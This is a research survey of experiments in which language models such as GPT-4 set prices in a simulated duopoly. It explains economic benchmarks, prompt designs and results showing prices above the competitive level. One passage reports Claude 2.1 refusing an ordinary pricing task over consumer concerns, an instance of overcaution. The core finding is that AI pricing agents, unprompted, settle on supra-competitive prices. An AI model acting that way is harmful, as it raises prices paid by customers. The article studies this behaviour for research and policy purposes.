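# Prices above the competitive level when language models set them in repeated Bertrand markets

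## What price counts as competitive, and why might two sellers stay above it?

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices, often many times a day and without a person approving each change. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that about a third of 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon were priced this way by 2015. Economists and competition authorities worry that such programs might together keep prices higher than competition would, even though each works only for its own seller.

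For years the evidence came from programs that learn by trial and error. Since late 2023 researchers have also tested large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. Two or more models set prices for rival sellers in a simulated market, round after round. The researchers tell them to pursue long-run profit without mentioning cooperation, and the models exchange no messages. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found that pairs of these models soon charged more than the price predicted under one-shot competition. Interpreting that finding requires a market in which the competitive price can be calculated.

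### The market

The Bertrand model of price competition goes back to the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand in 1883. Two sellers choose their prices at the same time, and customers then decide where to buy. If the goods are identical, everyone buys from the cheaper seller. When one seller charges more than cost, the other can therefore win all the customers by charging a cent less, so the undercutting stops only when price equals cost.

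Most goods are "differentiated", meaning they are not identical. Some customers will pay a little more for the brand they like, so the cheaper seller gains customers without winning them all. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, built a differentiated duopoly (a market with two sellers) to test Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error which price earns the most after each combination of past prices. This duopoly has since become the standard test market, and Fish and colleagues used it for language models.

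A "logit" formula gives the number of units that seller 1 sells in one period:

$$q_1 = \beta\,\frac{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}}{e^{(a_1-p_1)/\mu}+e^{(a_2-p_2)/\mu}+e^{a_0/\mu}}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two prices. The quality of each product, $a_1$ and $a_2$, is 2. The term with $a_0$ represents the outside option of buying from neither seller, and $a_0$ is 0. The differentiation parameter $\mu$ is 0.25, and as it approaches zero, the market approaches Bertrand's case of identical goods. The factor $\beta$ only scales the quantities. Fish and colleagues set it to 100 because they thought "80.4 units" would be more natural for a language model to read than "0.804 units". For a similar reason, they multiplied all prices and costs by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, then divided the results by the same number. Each unit costs the seller $c = 1$, so the first seller's profit is $(p_1 - 1)\,q_1$.

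The demand formula gives each option a weight, and an option's share of customers is its weight divided by the sum of the weights. With the standard values, the outside option of buying nothing has a weight of 1, and a product priced at 1.47 has a weight of about 8.2. If both sellers charge 1.47, each gets 8.2 parts out of 17.5, or 47 of every 100 potential customers, and about 6 buy nothing. The parameter $\mu$ determines how strongly customers react to a difference in price. At its standard value, a seller who charges 0.25 less than the rival sells about 2.7 times as much as the rival.

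### The Nash price and the monopoly price

The Nash price is the price at which neither seller could earn more this period by changing its own price alone. In this market it is 1.473, and each seller then sells 47.1 units and earns a profit of about 22.3. If one seller cuts its price to 1.40 while the other stays put, it gains customers but earns less on each unit, and its profit falls to about 21.8. Raising its price alone to 1.55 also reduces its profit to about 21.8.

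In general, a seller's best price is $c + \mu/(1-s)$, where $s$ is its share of all potential customers. When $s = 0.471$ for both sellers, that price is 1.473. The competitive price here is therefore 47 per cent above cost, because differentiation gives each seller some power over its own customers. "Competitive" in this literature means only that each seller is doing the best it can against the other's price.

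The monopoly price is what a single owner of both products would charge to maximise their joint profit. This owner worries about customers who stop buying altogether, but not about those who switch between the two products. The rule becomes $c + \mu/s_0$, where $s_0$ is the share of potential customers who buy nothing, and gives a price of 1.925 (printed as 1.92 or 1.93, depending on rounding). Each product then sells 36.5 units and earns about 33.75, about 50 per cent more than at the Nash price, while $s_0$ rises from 6 to 27 per cent. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) points out that without an outside option, customers could not leave and the joint owner could raise the price without limit.

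Both benchmarks depend on the market. Lee (2026) calculates in *Who Leads and Who Collects* that increasing the number of sellers from two to four, with everything else unchanged, lowers the Nash price to 1.33 and raises the monopoly price to 2.05. A price of 1.47, which is competitive in the duopoly, is therefore well above the competitive level in the four-seller market.

### Measuring how far above

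Any price above the Nash price is supra-competitive, whatever the reason for it. To compare results, researchers place prices on a scale. The price index is

$$\frac{p - p^{N}}{p^{M} - p^{N}}$$

where $p$ is the average price, $p^N$ the Nash price and $p^M$ the monopoly price. It is 0 at the Nash price and 1 at the monopoly price. The profit index, which Calvano and colleagues introduced for this market as the "average profit gain", puts profits in place of prices in the same fraction. The two can differ a good deal, as a few cases show in which both sellers charge the same:

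| Price charged by both | Units each sells | Profit of each | Price index | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.42 | 47.7 | 20.0 | −0.12 | −0.20 |
| 1.47 (Nash) | 47.1 | 22.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 43.5 | 30.4 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 36.5 | 33.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.40 | 14.4 | 20.1 | 2.05 | −0.19 |

At 1.70, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices, the sellers collect 71 per cent of the extra profit they would earn at the monopoly price. Profit rises steeply near the Nash price and very little near the monopoly price, so the last price increases earn the sellers little, though customers still pay more.

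Above the monopoly price, the profit index falls as prices rise. At about 2.35 the sellers are back to Nash profits, and at 2.40 they earn less than competitors would. The profit index is the same at 2.40 as at 1.42, although 2.40 is far above the monopoly price and 1.42 is below the competitive price. Lee therefore reports both indices and separately counts the runs in which prices go far above the monopoly level, which do occur with language models.

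The choice of scale can also make similar results look different. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs in this duopoly and report a price index of 0.67. Calvano and colleagues report a profit index of 0.85 for theirs. A price index of 0.67 corresponds to a price of about 1.77, and two sellers who both charge that price have a profit index of 0.86, so the two studies found nearly the same result. A percentage above the Nash price can look small because the monopoly price itself is only 31 per cent above it. Banerjee (2023), in *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, reports an average price of 1.646 for sellers run by neural networks, which is 12 per cent above the Nash price but 38 per cent of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price.

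### Why not cut the price?

Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and earn 33.75 each. If one seller wants to maximize only its current-period profit, its best price is 1.66. At that price, it sells 62 units and earns about 41.2, a gain of 7.4. The rival, still at 1.925, sells 22 units and earns about 20.1, so its profit falls by nearly twice the first seller's gain.

If the rival also maximizes only its current-period profit, its best response to 1.66 is 1.55. The best response to that is 1.51, and prices keep falling towards the Nash price of 1.47. A single seller can't bring them back up alone. If it returns to 1.925 while the other stays at the Nash price, it earns 11.8, about half of what it earned when both charged the Nash price.

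Repetition changes the calculation, because the seller who cuts must now reckon with what the rival does afterwards. The simplest case in the theory is a rule that both sellers follow: charge the monopoly price as long as nobody has undercut it, and after any cut charge the Nash price for ever. Let $\delta$, the discount factor, be the value a seller puts today on one unit of profit in the next period. Keeping to the high price is worth $33.75/(1-\delta)$. Cutting is worth 41.17 now and 22.29 in every later period, or $41.17 + 22.29\,\delta/(1-\delta)$. The cut pays only if

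$$\delta < \frac{41.17 - 33.75}{41.17 - 22.29} \approx 0.39$$

Calvano and colleagues give the same threshold, about 40 per cent, in a footnote. The threshold is easy to meet, because the cut is worthwhile only if a seller values next period's profit at less than two fifths of this period's, which corresponds to an interest rate above 150 per cent between pricing decisions. At a discount factor of 0.95, the usual value in the Q-learning studies, the cut gains 7.4 once and loses future profits worth about 218.

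The punishment also need not be permanent. If the sellers return to the high price after one period at the Nash price, the minimum discount factor rises to about 0.65, which a patient seller still easily exceeds. A lower price is easier to sustain. Two sellers can hold a price of 1.70 with a discount factor of 0.17 if the threat is a permanent return to Nash prices.

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission by Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), shows that the threshold is one half in the textbook case of two sellers with identical goods. A seller that cuts its price slightly captures the whole market and doubles its profit, but the price war that follows wipes profit out. When goods are differentiated, a seller gains less from cutting its price and loses less in the price war. In the standard duopoly the gain shrinks more than the loss, so high prices are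 somewhat easier to sustain. Additional sellers make high prices harder to sustain, because each has a smaller share of the high-price profit to lose and more customers to take. In the four-seller market the same calculation gives a threshold of about 0.56.

Ivaldi and colleagues name two conditions that a threat to punish price cuts must meet. The loss from the punishment must exceed the gain from the cut, and the sellers must have an interest in carrying out the threat after a cut. Returning to the Nash price meets the second condition because neither seller can do better at that price by changing its own price alone. The argument also requires that the sellers not know which period will be last. A seller who knew could cut its price in that period without being punished, and its rival, expecting this, would have a reason to cut one period earlier.

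For patient sellers, repeating the Nash price forever is an equilibrium, but so are 1.70, 1.925 and many other price paths. Ivaldi and colleagues say that economic theory offers little help in predicting which of them an industry will settle on. Experiments are therefore needed to find out which prices sellers choose.

### High prices and tacit collusion

Expected punishment can hold prices up, as shown above, but high prices can have other causes. Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, gives the example of firms persuading a government to impose a price floor, which keeps prices above the competitive level without collusion. He defines collusion as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the high price and punish it for departing from it. Collusion is tacit when firms arrive at these strategies without any agreement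 or message.

A supra-competitive price is an outcome that readers can see in a table of prices. Saying that the sellers tacitly collude is a claim about how they would respond if one of them cut its price, and a market where nobody cuts gives little evidence about that.

Fish and colleagues define "algorithmic collusion" broadly, so that prices above the competitive level count if learning algorithms reach them without anyone having designed them to. Under Harrington's definition, high prices alone are not enough. Calvano and colleagues agree with Harrington. They cite earlier simulations in which programs ended up above the competitive level even though they had no memory of past prices and so could not punish anyone. They suspect that these programs failed to learn the best strategy. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) uses the established label "spurious"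 collusion for such cases, and *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that Q-learning sellers can get stuck at a high price even when their strategies include no punishment. Sellers in these experiments do not know the demand formula, so one that has never tried a price of 1.66 may not know that charging it would raise its profit.

The Q-learning programs show how hard it can be to tell the explanations apart. When Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period, the rival cut its price too, and then both prices climbed back. They read this as punishment followed by forgiveness. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced the pattern, then forced a price rise instead. The rival's price also fell in 960 of 1,024 pairs, which is odd for a rule meant to discourage undercutting. The one-period cut was unprofitable in 92 per cent of pairs, as the punishment reading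 requires. But a program would have earned 17.5 per cent more on average by using the best strategy against its partner's fixed rule, so the high prices survived because the programs had stopped searching for better strategies. Banerjee's neural-network sellers, in the same market, behaved as the theory of collusion predicts, lowering their prices after a rival's cut and raising them after a rival's increase.

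A fall in the rival's price after a cut is weak evidence of punishment by itself. The best response to a cut from 1.92 to 1.66 is 1.55, so a rival that drops to 1.55 may only be maximizing its profit in the current period. To count as punishment, its response has to go beyond that best response and make the original cut unprofitable.

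## How is a language model set up to price round after round?

A language model has already been trained on a very large body of text, and a seller can put it to work by writing instructions in ordinary English. A Q-learning program, by contrast, starts with no information about prices and needs a long training period in the market. Fish and colleagues worked out a way to have language models set prices from written instructions over 300 periods, and their setup, the Fish protocol, is now a common starting point. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, use "Fish-style" for any setup in which the model receives the raw price history, including the rival's prices, and returns one price each period.

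### One period from the model's side

A language model takes in a text, called the prompt, and returns another text. In each period the experimenters' software sends each seller's prompt in a separate call, so a duopoly run takes at least 600 calls. Neither prompt contains anything written for the other seller. The software extracts the price from each reply, calculates sales and profits from the demand formula, and adds the results to the next period's prompts.

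The prompt opens with an instruction to help a user who is selling a product. It then gives the cost of making each unit ($1 in the simplest version) and the most that any customer would pay ($4.51 in that version). The model's notes from the previous period come next, in two files. PLANS is for pricing strategies to test next, and INSIGHTS is for conclusions about pricing so far. A table then lists up to 100 past periods, newest first, with the seller's price, the competitor's price, and the seller's sales and profit.

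The prompt ends with a form where the model writes its observations, then new text for PLANS and INSIGHTS, and finally a price as a bare number. The price comes last because language models tend to do better on complex tasks when they write out their reasoning first.

The notes exist because each call starts without any memory of earlier ones. If the model decides in period 40 to try a price of 1.80 for five periods, the table in period 41 will show that it charged 1.80, but only the notes can show that this was the start of a test. The notes can also preserve information from periods that have dropped out of the table. New notes overwrite the old ones, so a conclusion lasts only as long as the model keeps copying it.

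Fish and colleagues print a complete prompt from period 10 of one run. Its table holds these figures:

| Period | Own price | Competitor's price | Own sales | Own profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 40.83 | 32.66 |
| 8 | 1.85 | 1.85 | 39.23 | 33.35 |
| 7 | 1.95 | 1.90 | 32.89 | 31.25 |
| 6 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 21.53 | 24.76 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2.25 | 74.78 | 48.60 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 2.50 | 70.54 | 52.90 |
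| 3 | 2.50 | 2.25 | 9.00 | 13.50 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.75 | 21.19 | 21.19 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 3.75 | 88.07 | 44.04 |

The model writes its own notes about the market, and they can be wrong. In this prompt's INSIGHTS file, it put the ideal price at about $0.25 to $0.50 below the competitor's, and in the PLANS file it proposed to "continue" pricing slightly lower. But it had not undercut the competitor in any of the last four periods, and in its two best periods the price gaps were 0.75 and 0.60.

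They can also be only partly right. If the rival charges 1.80, the most profitable price for the current period is about 1.61 under the demand formula, which would earn 36.4. A price of 1.55, the top of the recommended range, would earn almost as much, but 1.30, the bottom, would earn only 25. The model does not have the formula and has to work from nine rows of figures in which both prices keep changing.

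The main experiments used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Its "temperature", which sets how much chance enters into each reply, was 1, the provider's default. Runs that start with identical prompts can therefore diverge, which is one reason to repeat the whole market many times. If a reply was not in the required format, the software asked again, up to ten times, before abandoning the run. Early trials in 2023 had shown that such checks were needed. In one example, from the slides of a 2025 talk by Fish and colleagues, GPT-4 entered the letter C as its price. With the final format, GPT-4 needed a retry in 0.3 per cent of cases in the single-seller test described below, against 9 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

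### What the prompt leaves out

The prompt omits the demand formula and the rival's costs, sales and profits. It contains no indication that the rival is a program, let alone the same program, and no suggestion to cooperate, avoid price wars or retaliate against a price cut. It also omits the number of periods, so the model cannot identify the last one.

Fish and colleagues also kept the exchanges out of the models' training data, so one seller's text could not reach the other through training.

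If prices rise under these conditions, nobody told the model to raise them. The model's pricing may still reflect ideas from its training. Fish and colleagues think it plausible that published antitrust cases and academic papers, perhaps including their own, influence how such models price. Researchers cannot yet trace a model's behaviour to particular documents, so they do not know where any tendency to avoid price cuts comes from.

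### Two versions of the instruction

The experimenters compared two instruction texts, P1 and P2, and kept the rest of the prompt the same. Both begin with the same passage, P0, which describes the task and makes it the top priority to "maximize the user's profit in the long run". Both then include an instruction to explore many pricing strategies. In the table, quotation marks show wording that appears in only one of the two texts.

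| | P1 | P2 |
|---|---|---|
| How to explore | No further guidance | "including possibly risky or aggressive options for data-gathering purposes" |
| What to keep in mind | "your primary goal of maximizing profit" | "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold" |
| Final advice | "you should not take actions which undermine profitability" | "Only lock in on a specific pricing strategy once you are confident" that it earns the most |

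P1 never mentions a rival, so the rival appears only as a row of prices in the table. P2 explicitly mentions both the rival and the benefit of charging less.

P1 led to higher prices than P2 in the duopoly. Fish and colleagues tested whether this was because the model under P1 lacked a fact stated only in P2, that pricing below the competitor typically sells more. They asked fresh copies of the model, with no market history, whether this was true, and the answer was yes in 20 out of 20 tries under each text. The fact was therefore available to the model either way, and P2 only made it more prominent.

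The texts differ in several phrases at once, so comparing them cannot show which phrase matters most. The remark about lower prices seems the most likely, but P1's final advice could matter just as much. Trying an unfamiliar price often reduces profit in the short run, so a model that takes the advice literally might avoid trying new prices, including lower ones.

### Three currency scales and a price limit

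The currency scales of 1, 3.2 and 10 make no difference to a Q-learning program, but they may matter to a language model. It might favour round numbers, or cut prices by ten cents out of habit, and ten cents is a tenth of the unit cost at one scale and a hundredth at another. Fish and colleagues therefore divided their runs equally among the three:

| Scale | Unit cost | Nash price | Monopoly price | Stated limit (approx.) |
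|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | $1.47 | $1.92 | $4.51 |
| 3.2 | $3.20 | $4.71 | $6.16 | $14.40 |
| 10 | $10.00 | $14.73 | $19.25 | $45.00 |

If a model tended to set the same price at every scale, say $4.99, that price would be far above the monopoly price at the first scale, between the competitive and monopoly prices at the second, and below cost at the third. Averaging over the scales prevents any one such tendency from determining the result.

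The stated limit on what customers would pay is meant to discourage absurdly high prices. The researchers set it at 2.34 times the monopoly price, a multiple drawn at random from between 1.5 and 2.5. The demand formula has no such cut-off, but it is very nearly true that no customer would pay more than the limit. At $4.51, the limit on the first scale, a seller would attract about 4 potential customers in 100,000 even if its rival had left the market. At 1.5 times the monopoly price, the lowest limit the draw allowed, it would still attract fewer than 3 in 100.

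The limit is therefore too high to hold prices down near the monopoly level. It also gives the model a large number to use in its reasoning. In another sample prompt, from period 2, the notes include a plan to start just above cost and raise the price in steps, taking the limit into account.

### Can the model find the right price alone?

Before putting two models in a market together, Fish and colleagues tested five models as the only seller, where a single price maximizes profit. At the first scale, that price is about 1.80. The duopoly's monopoly price is higher, at 1.92, because a joint owner of two products would keep some of the customers who left one for the other.

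Each model had three runs of 300 periods, one per currency scale, with only the common passage P0 as its instruction. A run counted as a success if the 10th and 90th percentiles of its prices in the last 100 periods both lay within 5 per cent of the best price. Any price in that band earns about 98 per cent of the maximum profit or more. The results, from December 2023 and January 2024, were as follows:

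| Model | Usable replies | Settled on a price | Settled on the best price |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude Instant | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude 2.1 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

GPT-4 was setting close to the best price within 100 periods, and in 96 per cent of the remaining periods it earned at least 99 per cent of the maximum possible profit. The other models failed in different ways. Llama 2 did not keep to the required reply format. Claude 2.1 ended two runs, in periods 2 and 6, by refusing the task ten times in a row. In one refusal, it raised the concern that its advice could "take advantage of consumers". These refusals provide little evidence of how well it can set prices.

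Claude Instant shows most clearly why the test matters, because it settled on a wrong price in every run. Two copies of such a model in a duopoly might also settle on a price, and if it were above 1.47, they would look like two patient sellers keeping the price above the competitive level. They could just as well have stopped searching too early, a problem economists have already seen with Q-learning programs. That explanation is less likely for a model that finds the best price when it has no rival.

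Fish and colleagues regard the test as necessary but not sufficient for using a model in a duopoly. A lone seller faces the same demand every period, so it can try different prices and compare the profits. In a duopoly, the profit from a given price changes whenever the rival changes its price, so a model could pass the first test and still misjudge what a price cut would earn. Three runs per model is also a small number, although GPT-4 later succeeded in all 12 further runs.

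The earlier failures were by models from 2023. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) ran the same kind of test before repeating the duopoly experiment with a cheaper model. DeepSeek-V3 failed the test, but the updated DeepSeek-V3.1 set prices well enough to be used.

In *EconEvals*, Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) turned the test into a "competency score" that they report next to each model's tendency to collude. They also built a harder pricing task, in which a lone seller has up to ten products and the model has to discover a regular pattern in how demand shifts. Among eight models released between May 2024 and November 2025, scores on the hardest version rose by about 18 percentage points a year. Models still differed widely: with a single product, Gemini 3 Pro Preview anticipated the shifts in 10 of 12 markets, while GPT-5 adapted its prices much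 less effectively.

### How much do the notes matter?

Fish and colleagues tested the notes in the single-seller market as well, in June and October 2024. They ran GPT-4 12 times under each of four conditions and counted the runs that settled on the best price:

| Notes carried to the next period | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| PLANS and INSIGHTS | 12 of 12 |
| PLANS only | 12 of 12 |
| INSIGHTS only | 11 of 12 |
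| Neither | 6 of 12 |

In all four conditions the model wrote both files each period, and the software then erased any that the condition excluded. The model therefore had the same opportunity to reason before it chose a price, so the comparison isolates the effect of carrying the notes into the next call. If carrying them forward made no difference, a gap as large as 12 versus 6 would appear in only about one comparison in 70. The difference between 11 and 12 is too small to be meaningful, so either file alone seems to be enough.

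With neither file, the model still had the table of the last 100 periods, so its performance fell because it had to interpret the same figures afresh every time, with no record of what it was testing. The experiment does not show whether notes raise or lower prices when there is a rival.

Memory of this kind is now a standard part of systems built on language models, and later studies provide it in different ways. In *EconEvals* the model reads and writes its notes through software tools. Lee keeps a plan and an insight but limits each to 40 words, shortens the table to 20 periods and uses a trimmed version of P1. Lee also tells the model how many firms there are and that the game will last an unknown number of rounds. Such changes may affect prices, as Bichler and colleagues found that the market information a model sees matters more than the format in which it gives its price.

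## What did the first GPT-4 duopolies do?

GPT-4 was the only one of five models to find the best price when it had no rival, so Fish and colleagues used it for both sellers in their duopoly. In December 2023 and January 2024 they ran the market 42 times, giving both sellers instruction text P1 in 21 runs and P2 in the other 21. Each run lasted 300 periods, and the researchers averaged prices and profits over periods 251 to 300, which left out the early periods when the models were still trying different prices.

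### Prices and profits under the two texts

Both texts led to prices and profits above the competitive level. Under P2, which mentions that lower prices sell more, the averages were about halfway between the two benchmarks:

| | Nash | P2 average | Monopoly | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 1.47 | 1.689 | 1.92 | 0.48 |
| Profit of each seller | 22.3 | 28.6 | 33.75 | 0.55 |

Customers paid about 15 per cent more than at the Nash price. If both sellers charge 1.689, about 13 of every 100 potential customers buy nothing, compared with 6 at the Nash price.

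The average profit is lower than the 30.1 each seller would earn if both always charged the average price of 1.689. This is because prices varied, and profit falls more when both prices are below the average than it rises when they are equally far above it. Each seller earns 6.7 less when both charge 1.50 than when both charge 1.689, but only 3.5 more when both charge 1.88.

Under P1, prices were higher still, and in some runs they exceeded the monopoly price. Profits came close to the monopoly level. The paper shows the P1 results mainly in a figure, with one point for each run, so there is no published average to compare with the 1.689 for P2. Nor can the price be inferred very precisely from the profits, because two sellers who charge the same price earn at least about 97 per cent of the monopoly profit at any price between 1.80 and 2.05.

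Fish and colleagues compared the two texts with Welch's t-test, which checks whether two averages differ by more than chance would explain and allows the two groups to have different spreads. They used only one seller's price from each run. The two sellers react to each other, so counting both would treat 21 runs as 42 separate observations. If the texts really led to the same average price, a gap as large as the one they found would appear less than once in 100,000 comparisons. The gap in profits is also statistically significant, but the evidence for it is weaker (p < 0.05 in the latest version). Weaker evidence is expected when profit hardly changes near the monopoly price and falls above it.

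When both sellers charge 1.689, a seller's most profitable price for the current period is about 1.57, which would raise its profit by only 5 per cent. A model that has to learn from a table of past prices could easily miss a gain that small. At the monopoly price, the most profitable price cut raises current profit by 22 per cent. The P1 sellers were therefore passing up a much larger short-run gain, so their prices are harder to explain as a small error.

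The agents could still have been mistaken about what a price cut would earn, and average prices can't show whether they were. The wording of the paper's abstract has become more cautious on this point. In 2024 it was that the pricing agents "autonomously collude". By May 2025 it was that they "quickly and autonomously reach supracompetitive prices and profits", which describes what the researchers measured. The title still refers to collusion, in the researchers' broad sense of the word.

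### Checks on the result

In the main experiment, the same two prices always produced the same sales. Real demand fluctuates, and the high prices might depend on the models getting information without that noise. So in early 2024, Fish and colleagues repeated all 42 runs with random demand shocks. In each period, the software set the value of buying nothing, $a_0$, to −0.05, 0 or 0.05 with equal probability. They also added a sentence to each prompt warning that market conditions change and that the same price might earn different profits on different days.

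Prices and profits again ended above the competitive level under both texts, and P1 again led to higher prices than P2 (p < 0.001). The shocks barely change the benchmarks, so these results are easy to compare with the original ones.

The shocks were mild, however. A shock changes each seller's sales by about 1 per cent when both charge the Nash price and by about 5 per cent when both charge the monopoly price. A rival's price cut from 1.92 to 1.66 would reduce a seller's sales by about 40 per cent. The sellers could also still see each other's prices, so neither had reason to mistake a bad period for a secret price cut. The experiment shows that prices stay high despite some noise in profits, but it did not test what happens when sellers have to guess whether a rival has undercut them.

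Fish and colleagues also checked whether missing information could explain the gap between P1 and P2. They cite Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, who found that Q-learning programs can behave very differently once they have the information that a higher price reduces sales. Missing information is unlikely to explain the gap, because fresh copies of the model, when asked, always answered that undercutting the rival sells more, whichever text they had. But the question repeated P2's remark almost word for word, and a model can answer correctly when asked directly without using that fact when it sets a price.

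The theory of repeated competition suggests that prices may fall if sellers care less about the future. In spring 2025, Fish and colleagues changed the goal in P2 to say that profit received sooner is "always preferred to profit received later". In 12 runs the average price was 1.685, almost the same as the original 1.689, and the average profit was 28.3 instead of 28.6. This result is consistent with the theory, because the new wording doesn't say how strong the preference should be. Sellers can sustain a price of 1.70 with a discount factor as low as 0.17, so even quite impatient sellers would have no reason to undercut.

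The researchers also tested the same kind of agent in an auction, where two GPT-4 bidders competed for an item worth the same to both and the winner paid its own bid. Under competition, both bid the full value and earn nothing. Over 12 runs with a text pointing out that lower bids lead to lower payments, the average profit was 11.5 per cent of the item's value. Over 12 runs with a text pointing out that higher bids are more likely to win, it was 0.6 per cent, so GPT-4 was able to compete away nearly all the profit. The wording had a larger effect here than in the pricing experiment, where P2 still left prices well above the Nash price.

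In further runs, the sellers had different prompts or products of unequal quality, and prices stayed above the competitive level. All of these experiments used one simple market and lasted 300 periods, and Fish and colleagues leave more complicated markets and other time horizons to future research. GPT-4 is now old, but when they reran P1 with GPT-5.2 in 2026, prices also ended above the Nash price.

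### Earlier duopolies with GPT-4

Han, Wu and Xiao (2023) had two copies of GPT-4 compete on price before Fish and colleagues did. They published the experiment in August 2023 in *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT*. They adapted agent-based modelling, in which researchers simulate many individual decision-makers and observe what happens when they interact. Traditional versions give each agent fixed rules or a learning algorithm. Han and colleagues used a language model instead and called the approach "smart agent-based modelling".

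Their market is also a differentiated duopoly, but with a simpler demand formula:

$$q_1 = 1400 - 200\,p_1 + 100\,p_2$$

A seller sells 200 fewer units for each dollar it adds to its own price and 100 more for each dollar its rival adds. Each unit costs $2. The Nash price is 6, with a profit of 3,200 for each seller, and the monopoly price is 8, with a profit of 3,600. Sellers have less to gain from high prices than in the standard duopoly, since the monopoly profit is 12.5 per cent above the Nash profit, compared with about 50 per cent in the standard duopoly. High prices are also harder to sustain. If the punishment for a price cut is a permanent return to the Nash price, the sellers need a discount factor of at least 0.53 to hold the monopoly price, compared with 0.39 in the standard duopoly.

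The sellers started at a price equal to cost and saw the results of the last 20 rounds. Every 20 rounds they also received averages from earlier rounds, reviewed their past strategies and wrote a new one. In the main version, the instructions encouraged them to "actively explore" prices to increase profit.

In both 800-round runs of this version, prices settled at around 7, halfway between the Nash and monopoly prices. The sellers started near the Nash price, raised their prices to the monopoly price and found that going higher did not increase their profits. After trying to undercut each other a few times, they stayed at about 7. At that price each seller earns 3,500, and the gain over the Nash profit is three quarters of what it would be at the monopoly price.

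Han and colleagues also varied how similar the two products were. When the products were so different that neither seller's price affected the other's sales, both sellers charged 8, the best price for a seller without a rival. When the products were identical, the price ended slightly above the cost of 2. These results suggest that GPT-4 was responding to the market and not just picking a markup. However, Han and colleagues ran the test with identical products only once, and Bichler and colleagues have since found that sellers with the P1 text can keep prices high even when the products are identical.

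Prices depended on the instructions in these experiments too. Without the encouragement to explore, the sellers hardly changed their prices over 400 rounds. When the researchers told them to price aggressively, even a small cut by one seller could start a price war, and the market alternated between high prices and price wars for 2,000 rounds.

*Smart Agent-Based Modeling* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), a second paper from the same group, uses the pricing market as one of three case studies, alongside an emergency evacuation and plea bargaining. The group ran each version five times and presents one sample run of each. With regular strategy reviews, prices settled at about 7 after 400 rounds. Without the reviews, prices settled at about 6.3, and profits were about 3,300 instead of about 3,500.

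Fish and colleagues tested their PLANS and INSIGHTS files only with a single seller, so this comparison is useful early evidence that planning can raise prices when there is a rival. It doesn't show that the written plans were responsible. Sellers without the reviews saw only the last 20 rounds, while the reviews also gave sellers averages from up to 400 past rounds, and this longer record could have raised prices by itself.

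Both papers call the price of 7 tacit collusion, but their definition of the term is easy to meet. They count collusion as stable if the average price change stays below 0.5 for 100 rounds in a row and prices remain between the Nash and monopoly levels. Two sellers who got stuck at 6.10 and never tried another price would qualify. The researchers saw sellers respond to price cuts in some runs, but they never forced a cut to test whether the response made the cut unprofitable.

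The instructions were also worded more cooperatively than those of Fish and colleagues. They called the rival "the other player" and said that the game was not zero-sum and that the goal was not to beat the other player. All of this is true of the market, but it tells the model that both sellers can gain together, which a model given the prompts of Fish and colleagues has to work out for itself.

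The early studies showed that two copies of GPT-4 could settle above the Nash price. They could not show how often this happens or how much the final price varies, because the first paper had only one or two runs for most versions and the second reported one run per version. Fish and colleagues added the repeated runs needed for statistical tests, more neutral instructions, and a market in which economists had already studied Q-learning. Garra and others have since built on their design.

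### The same market in English and Portuguese

The earlier approach has continued alongside the Fish protocol. In *Smart Agent-Based Modelling with LLMs* (2026), Neves and Bussmann of CADE, Brazil's competition authority, reused the market and software of Han and colleagues but replaced GPT-4 with two newer models. To test whether the language of the instructions makes a difference, they used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in English and Portuguese, and Sabiá-3, a model by the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, in Portuguese. "Neutral" sellers were told only to maximise profit, while "active" sellers were also encouraged to explore.

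The table gives the results for sellers who could not exchange messages. The profit index rescales the two sellers' average profit so that 3,200 is 0 and 3,600 is 1.

| Model and language | Instruction | Median prices | Mean profits | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, English | Neutral | 6.80 and 6.20 | 3,171 and 3,184 | −0.06 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Neutral | 7.10 and 7.00 | 3,546 and 3,443 | 0.74 |
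| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Neutral | 7.49 and 7.36 | 3,430 and 3,421 | 0.56 |
| Gemini, English | Active | 7.30 and 7.30 | 3,331 and 3,411 | 0.43 |
| Gemini, Portuguese | Active | 8.30 and 8.30 | 3,555 and 3,560 | 0.89 |
| Sabiá-3, Portuguese | Active | 7.01 and 8.90 | 4,413 and 2,208 | 0.28 |

All the median prices are above the Nash price of 6, and Neves and Bussmann conclude that the sellers tacitly colluded in every case. That is hard to accept for the neutral English sellers, who earned slightly less than they would have at the Nash price. Their prices swung widely and were above 6 in only 68 per cent of rounds. Unlike the averages of Fish and colleagues, these figures include the early rounds, so they may understate what the sellers earned after prices settled.

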